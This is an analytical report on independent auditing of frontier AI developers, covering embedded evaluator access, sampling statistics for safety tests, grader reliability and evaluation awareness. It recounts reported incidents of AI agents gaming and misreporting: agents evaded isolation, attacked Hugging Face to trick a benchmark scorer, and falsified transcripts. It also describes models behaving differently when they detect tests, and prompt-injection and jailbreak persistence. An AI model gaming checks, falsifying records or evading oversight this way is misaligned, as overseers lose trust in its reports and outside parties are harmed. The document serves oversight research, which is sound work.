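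A related objection is that the levels describe an audit's inputs more than the quality of its results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Two teams given the same access for the same six months could produce audits of different quality if only one knew which logs to examine.

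Buyers may also mistake an assurance level for a safety grade. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Several contributors to the scheme work for organisations that could get more work if developers adopt it, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

The explicit list of what an auditor has taken on trust is the part most worth keeping. It lets readers who don't share that trust discount the result accordingly, which they can't do if they are told only that an "independent assessment" took place.

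### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses in monitoring.

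Between these two exercises, METR investigated a real attack. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

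The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

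The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had said the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. After studying the transcripts, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If that's right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but the investigators would have learned even less from a list of its network connections.

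The investigators also checked whether they had been given enough transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript each one came from. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any inspector who depends on records selected by a developer could use the same method.

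However, the investigation had serious limits:

- The team couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data.
- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out.
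- OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR stated that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

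OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators' account of how the agents behaved is unusually detailed, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI had complied with its own safety framework, because that wasn't one of the questions.

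Both companies have since promised more. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes reported that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

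OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and the planned investigations but argues that the agreements give less access than Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do, a company can meet the accord without giving assessors employee-level access.

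### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment down into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; the models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
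| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; evaluators' independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
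| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government | The senior employee in charge of safety, then the board; governments at a later stage |

The proposed scope focuses on the AI that developers use in their own work, because internal agents may have broad permissions and few restrictions. To assess monitoring, an evaluator would check whether it covers the activity that matters, recognises harmful behaviour, and alerts someone in time to prevent damage. To assess permissions, the evaluator would test whether agents can break out of their restricted environments and whether they can reach anything their tasks don't require. Assessing alignment would include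 examining models during training and asking technical staff whether they expect current methods to still work in three, six and twelve months.

As far as Charnock and colleagues knew in September, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of permissions and security controls. They leave model weight protection, regulatory compliance, and the company's wider governance for later. That is reasonable for a new kind of inspection, but an auditor who has to check a whole safety framework must cover those subjects too.

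They suggest a rule of parity for access. The evaluator can open any file that an employee who assesses the same risks can open, and the developer has to give a reason for refusing anything else the evaluator asks for. This is much easier to apply than a list of permitted documents, which nobody could write in advance. But if a company keeps its own safety staff away from a sensitive project, evaluators with the same access won't see the project either. The agreement should therefore let evaluators ask about what those staff can't see.

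A fixed period is easy to plan for, but it's hard to choose its length before anyone understands the systems. The OpenAI investigation took three times as long as planned. A review that lasts until the evaluators finish avoids this problem but creates arguments about when they have finished. Continuous assessment lets evaluators see changes as they happen and check that fixes still work, so Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI progress already justifies it. They accept that evaluators may grow too friendly with the people they assess if they share an office, and suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded periodically review the findings.

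Until continuous assessment is possible, they would combine regular reviews with extra ones after specified events. Leaving the timing to developers is worse, because they may invite evaluators in only when they expect good news. Event triggers also have a weakness, since often only the developer will know that one has occurred. (Unannounced visits could help, but they are harder to arrange.)

The terms should include a *safe harbour*, a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Without it, evaluators have a strong incentive to hold back when attacking the developer's systems.

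A developer has the most to gain from a weak agreement at the publication stage. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings, as long as the public still learned that the assessment had taken place. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part. But companies would use it mainly to block bad reports, so the published ones would give a misleadingly favourable picture. Just learning that an assessment took place could also reassure people who ought to be worried. Charnock and colleagues rightly recommend giving evaluators editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

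METR's report on its exercise at Anthropic doesn't describe a formal route for escalating a problem the company declined to fix. Naming a senior employee to answer for such problems would help, but that person might play down bad news or lack the power to act on it, so Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. They would eventually add a government body for cases where the company's own governance fails, though they expect that to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

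### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic points out that some of the evidence about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. But an evaluator in the office may also overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and the developer can't take that information back.

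Other industries have for decades given outsiders access to confidential material while guarding against leaks. When European Central Bank inspectors visit a bank, they work in a lockable room and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, reviewers may read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers, but may not take copies away. AI developers can issue company laptops, log what evaluators do, keep them away from unrelated work, and check any material that leaves the building. Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would add protection. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival, since employees may be free to take a job there immediately.

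They also argue that embedding inspectors can be safer than giving them the same access remotely. Remote access often means sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's network could steal them. Security concerns are therefore a better reason to bring inspectors into the building than to keep them out.

Technical methods may eventually let an inspector run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. PySyft, a framework from OpenMined, uses protected areas of a chip for this purpose. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

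Safeguards can also go too far. A developer that decides which notes an evaluator may keep has considerable control over what the evaluator can later prove. The developer can reasonably screen notes for model weights or passwords, but not for criticism.

The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report on the breach. An AI developer that invites evaluators in may similarly create evidence for future lawsuits, which a competitor that keeps them out avoids. An agreement can require evaluators to tell the developer about any legal demand and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material, but a court could still order disclosure. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing wouldn't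 be worth much. They also recognise that voluntary assessments put the most open companies at a disadvantage. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage.

The weakest objection is that evaluators take up staff time. Evaluators need vetting, equipment, supervision and answers to their questions, but companies already provide much of this whenever they hire someone. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented even one such incident could easily save more time and money than it used. Evaluators' time is scarcer than developers' staff time, because few organisations can do this work, and sending people to work inside one developer takes them away from testing other models.

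When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial audit standards allow. The report would then count the refusal against the company instead of leaving the subject out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may not achieve much if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

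### Resident inspectors in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets. These programmes show that inspectors can work inside a company for years without stopping its work or revealing its secrets. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he made his commitment.

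Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The staffing objection also has some force, since six people can't watch everything that happens at a frontier developer, although Anthropic is bringing in other evaluators.

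Authority is the most important difference. A bank can't dismiss its examiners for finding a problem, because the law gives them the right to be there. METR's team depends on a promise that Anthropic made unilaterally and could withdraw. Even so, outsiders with this access can find and publish problems that nobody outside the company would otherwise know about, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evaluators working inside OpenAI are also there by invitation, but the EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model by law.

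## Testing the model: sample sizes, thresholds and error

Even an inspector with an employee's access sees only a small sample of what a model does. A popular assistant may answer millions of requests a day, while the inspector has time to check a few thousand. How much the inspector can conclude from that sample depends on fairly simple statistics and on several practical problems that the statistics leave out.

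### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails in 1% of trials. One trial will come out clean 99% of the time, and ten independent trials will all come out clean about 90% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). For a failure rate of p and n independent trials:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

An inspector who has seen no failures can rule out every failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound, which is about 3 divided by the number of trials. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a method for turning plain-language descriptions into engineering models and found no failures in 604 cases. The 95% upper bound on the method's failure rate is therefore about 0.5%, but according to the paper this holds only for the mixture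 of cases tested.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an inspector needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If people use the product ten million times a day, a rate just under that limit still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. But if every trial was a harmful request, and only one real use in 1,000 is harmful, the same rate allows about ten failures a day. A requirement should state whether its failure rate is per use or per harmful request.

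Verifying very low failure rates by testing alone is impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers 99% of a program's inputs, the inspector has to sample only the other 1%, and 30 million runs are enough. This could help with a filter or a perm system, but proving anything of this kind about a language model's answers is much harder.

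The "95%" means that if the inspector tested many models whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, about one in twenty would pass by luck. It is not the chance that a model that passes is good enough. If most of the models tested are bad, a large share of those that pass may be bad too.

### The inspector's two errors

The test with 2,995 trials keeps the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5%, but it often fails models that should pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure.

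The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. If the inspector allows three failures in about 7,750 trials, the risk of passing a system at the limit is still 5%, but the system with a rate of 1 in 2,000 now passes about 46% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
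| 3 | About 7,750 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 5% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a model that is far better than the requirement or a long test. Long tests are practical when a computer can run and grade them. But if each trial takes a skilled tester an hour, the longest test in the table would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

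Allowing failures makes sense only if the failures are of similar, tolerable severity. If a model gives one tester working instructions for a nerve agent, the inspector should investigate that answer however many failures the table allows.

The table also applies only if the developer gets one try. A developer whose system is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if it can take ten independent tests and submit the best, its chance rises to about 40%. An inspector who watches the results and stops when they look favorable creates a similar problem. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a type of statistical bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops, but requires more trials. The simpler solution is to fix the number of trials in advance and report every test the developer took, including those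 it failed.

### Persistence

Attackers can keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. An attacker with a script can make that many attempts in an afternoon. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and showing this would take roughly 300,000 trials without a successful attack.

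A requirement should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets, and how many the model gets in tests of what it can do. Government institutes from several countries ran a joint test of AI agents in which two models each made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model solved 57% of the exercises in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 49%. An inspector who had tried each exercise only once would have missed some of what these models could do.

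*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent from prepared points along a dangerous task with several steps. In such a task, the risk from a persistent agent depends heavily on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the task has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the agent gets 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is about 1.8%.

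The same test record can therefore support very different conclusions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a record of ten clean trials at each of four steps and ask how many attempts the agent can have if its chance of finishing must stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure erases all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Real agents can often save files and notes, so an inspector shouldn't assume that they start over after each failure.

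These results also assume that the agent's chance of passing a step is never higher in real use than in the test, which the test doesn't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that testing steps separately can hide a link between them, much like the link between escape attempts and weak containment that can undermine a safety case. For example, the few attackers who get past the first step may know a phrase that makes the model comply with everything, which will also get them past the second.

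### Why real tests prove less than the arithmetic

The 3/n rule needs independent trials, and trials of AI models are often not independent. Say an inspector runs 3,000 trials by sending 100 requests 30 times each. If the model nearly always treats a given request in the same way, the repeats add little, and the inspector has something close to 100 trials. A clean result then puts the failure rate below about 3% instead of 0.1%. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, where m is the number of repeats and r is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1:

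effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Even a weak resemblance of 0.1 makes the 3,000 trials equivalent to only about 770 independent ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference* recommends randomising prompts and resetting caches (stores of earlier results that a system may reuse) to make trials more independent. Writing 3,000 different requests would be better still but take much longer.

The requests in a test may also differ from those in real use. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. It uses a statistical method to estimate how much results vary from question to question, and demonstrates it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The method gives a margin of error for questions like those in the test, but an inspector can't use it to predict how the model will handle kinds of questions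 the test left out. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than in real use.

The format of the questions can change the conclusion drawn from a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of practical virology on which two OpenAI models, o1 and the newer o3, both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators asked the models to pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first scores would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

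Faults in the test environment can have a similar effect. In the joint test of agents, the instructions for one hacking exercise gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults such as missing files or broken connections in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. When a test is meant to show that a model can't hack, such faults make the model look safer than it is. The inspector should check that each task is possible before counting a failure as evidence that the model can't do it.

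### Graders that make mistakes

Tests can produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so testers usually have another language model grade them. The joint exercises compared these graders with people. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which covered chat responses in ten languages, found that the grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Agents were harder to grade, and *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average.

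The graders were usually too lenient. They often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One grader recorded an "outright refusal" even after noting that the agent had started on a harmful task. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both graders of agents were stricter than the human annotators.

An inspector can adjust for a grader that misses harmful answers if they know what share it misses. If the grader catches only 70% of them, a run of 2,995 answers with none flagged shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 700, not 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the inspector needs about 4,280 answers with none flagged.

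False alarms matter as well when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches eight of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 18 in total. A person should therefore read everything the grader flags. Finding out what it misses is harder, because a random sample of a few hundred unflagged answers may contain no harmful ones. One solution is to plant answers that experts have already judged harmful and count how many the grader catches.

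Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. In the test of agents, graders disagreed about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name was harmless, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. But graders can discuss such cases and agree on a rule before the next test.

### How hard the tester tries

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do by improving its instructions, providing tools and allowing it more time to reason. It can affect test results considerably. In a pilot in late 2024, three government institutes gave the same reading test to the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model scored 73.3% when tested by Britain, 77.5% by Singapore and 82.7% by the United States.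 The American team spent extra time on its prompts and had the model reason step by step.

If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with an 80% limit, the model would have passed in London and Singapore and failed in Washington. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or the tester didn't try very hard, and a developer that wants to release its model has no incentive to find out which.

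Letting a model process more text doesn't always help it succeed. In the joint test of agents, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. One model used up its budget on about 81% of the harder tasks that it failed, but mostly repeated itself. More capable models may make better use of a larger budget, so an inspector should plot the success rate against the budget, as Seah and colleagues did. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a minimum for what the model can do.

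Elicitation can also exaggerate a model's abilities, because a tester who keeps adjusting the instructions until the model does well on one set of questions may have found instructions that work only for those questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same international network under its new name, recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the tester doesn't look at until the final run. The final set must still be large enough for the statistics, so an inspector who needs 2,995 trials and keeps only a quarter of the questions for the final run has to start with about 12,000, unless a smaller share is enough for tuning.

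### Borderline results

Accredited laboratories have long dealt with imprecise measurements. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document its *decision rule*, which states how it accounts for measurement uncertainty. Suppose a coffee pot may leak at most 0.50 milliamps of current and the laboratory's meter is accurate to within 0.04. Under a strict rule, the laboratory passes only pots that measure 0.46 or less. The gap of 0.04 is called a *guard band*.

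An AI inspector can do the same with counts. Take the illustrative requirement that fewer than 1% of 1,000 harmful requests get a usable answer. Ten usable answers would be exactly 1%, but a model at the limit will often produce fewer than ten by luck. With 95% confidence:

- Four or fewer usable answers show that the rate is below 1%, so the model passes.
- Sixteen or more show that it is above 1%, so the model fails.
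- Anything from five to 15 leaves the question open.

Someone has to decide how to treat an inconclusive result. If the developer must prove that its model is good enough, the result counts as "not shown", and the developer can pay for a longer test. If the inspector must prove that the model is bad, the result counts as a pass, which would give developers a reason to prefer small tests. With 100 requests, the inspector would need four usable answers to prove a violation, and a model with twice the permitted failure rate would pass about 86% of the time.

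For severe risks, the developer should carry the burden of proof, because it can pay for more trials and benefits from the release. For minor requirements, such as how quickly staff answer complaints, it may be fairer to split the risk and compare the measured figure directly with the limit. Either rule is defensible if the inspector announces it before the test. If the grader's accuracy or the choice of prompts could move the result by several points, a guard band based only on the number of trials is far too narrow, because it covers only sampling error.

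### Whether different testers agree

To check whether laboratories can trust one another's results, an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their answers. The closest equivalent for AI is a series of joint exercises run by the international network of government institutes, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union. The network had run three of these exercises by the time it published its guide in July 2026.

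| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | One model on arithmetic, reading and multilingual questions | Three institutes |
| Second, 2025 | Two models' responses to harmful requests | Ten languages; over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| Third, 2025 | Two models as agents handling fraud and private data, and two others as hackers | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

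The pilot is the best evidence on agreement between testers, because three teams tested one model independently. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final number. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

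A gap of more than six points on school arithmetic, where nobody disputes the right answers, suggests larger gaps are likely on harder questions. But the pilot shows that testers can find the cause of a disagreement if they keep full records. The remaining 1.6-point difference between Britain and the United States was larger than either team's stated margin of error.

The later exercises provide less evidence about agreement between laboratories, because Singapore ran most of the tests on chat responses and on agents handling fraud and private data, while the other institutes mainly translated the tasks and graded the answers. Each language had different graders, so a difference between French and Korean scores may partly reflect differences in grading. However, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses,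 not to the evaluators' subjectivity.

The test of agents was run once per language and produced average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points, so most comparisons between two languages are weak. Canada's and France's chapters of the report also give different English scores for the same model, 57.1% and 60%. The report's key findings on hacking swap the names of two models. In the detailed analysis, higher temperature (a setting for the randomness of answers) hurt Model E, but the summary names Model F.

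Canada's team noticed that models were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files in Farsi than in English. The team suspected this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If a model passes an inspection for this reason, its next version could fail.

These exercises involved few models, and Llama-3.1 405B is now far behind the frontier. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which several independent inspectors judge a current frontier model against the same safety requirement. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that began this summer and tests models on data that developers haven't seen. Using unseen data should make it harder for developers to train for the test, but NIST has warned against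 drawing strong conclusions from the early results.

### What a test report should contain

A reader can't apply any of this to a report that gives only a score. The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report should state, among other things:

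- how many questions the test contained, with an example
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were switched on
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- how many runs they made, and the margin of error
- whether anyone compared an automated grader with people
- how human experts did on the same test
- what result would have changed the conclusion

Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. STREAM lets the developer show those details to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

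Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what would falsify the conclusions. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

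All three researchers also worked on STREAM, the standard they were marking companies against, and the companies hadn't seen it when they wrote their reports. As with the scores for safety frameworks, a high mark would show only that a company had written the right things down.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. NAAIMES builds on that draft and tells outside evaluators to report their uncertainty, keep full logs, record every setting, and check automated graders against human judgment. It also treats pre-registering the experiments and a draft report as best practice. The EU's Code of Practice is less specific, but requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to) and external validity (the results hold outside the test).

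There is still no agreed format for the report. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says network members support report templates but couldn't agree on how flexible they should be. The network's guide also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies, and the interpretation of results. An inspector checking the White House accord's clause on hacking needs all four. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next. Until then, an inspector can use STREAM's checklist for other kinds of tests and add three items that matter for a verdict: the decision rule, the number of attempts an attacker was allowed, and every earlier test the developer took.

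## When a system behaves differently under inspection

A test report can contain everything on that checklist and still be misleading, because the model may have behaved differently than it would outside a test. Staff may also prepare for a visit by tidying the logs, putting their best people on duty and giving the inspector a version with every filter switched on. These problems need different remedies, because a surprise visit gives staff no time to prepare but doesn't by itself change the behavior of the model, which responds only to its input.

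### Volkswagen and the hospitals

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to switch on their full emissions controls only during official tests. The laboratories measured the exhaust accurately, and the cars passed. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation measured cars on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act in September 2015.

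Measuring emissions under ordinary driving conditions helped, whereas more laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. But a gap between test and use doesn't prove that anybody cheated, because the test may be unlike real driving. Some other diesel cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, although they had no software for cheating the test.

People react to inspectors too. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found in 2017 that patients admitted to US hospitals during unannounced accreditation visits were slightly less likely to die than patients admitted in other weeks. The staff couldn't have prepared for these visits, so the most likely explanation is that they worked differently while the inspectors were there. An inspector who judged the hospital by that week would have rated it a little too highly.

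Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI system may recognise a test even if its developer never programmed it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about how its work would be graded purely as a result of training to improve its abilities. An inspector therefore can't rule out the problem by establishing that the developer is honest.

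### How testers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to measure it is to ask models which is which. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family scored highest.

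The results depend on the details of the method. A fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08, and every model that judged the sessions found them more like real use when a Claude model had given the answers. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should also give an upper limit on how well it spots tests without being asked, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

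Testers can instead read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing that down. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between test prompts and real ones inside all six models it examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation in which a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates internal activity into text produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The model considered the possibility of a test in its written reasoning only much later, and briefly.

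The apparent frequency of awareness depends on which of these methods the tester uses. Forkast reports what Apollo Research found in the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from internal activity, which count only cases where awareness seemed to shape a choice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the results of asking GPT-5.2 directly.

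| What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Samples in which the model wrote about being in an alignment test | 43% for a version of GPT-5.5; 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Audit transcripts in which internal activity linked awareness to a choice | 32% for Claude Opus 5; 35% for Mythos 5.1; 36% for Opus 5.5; 43% for Mythos 5.2 |
| Sessions that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests when asked | Almost 100% of traditional tests; 5.4% of real use |

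The two figures of 43% are unrelated. The fall to 16% is also ambiguous, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests or just written about them less. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. Neo Research, the lab behind that finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

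### What awareness does to the results

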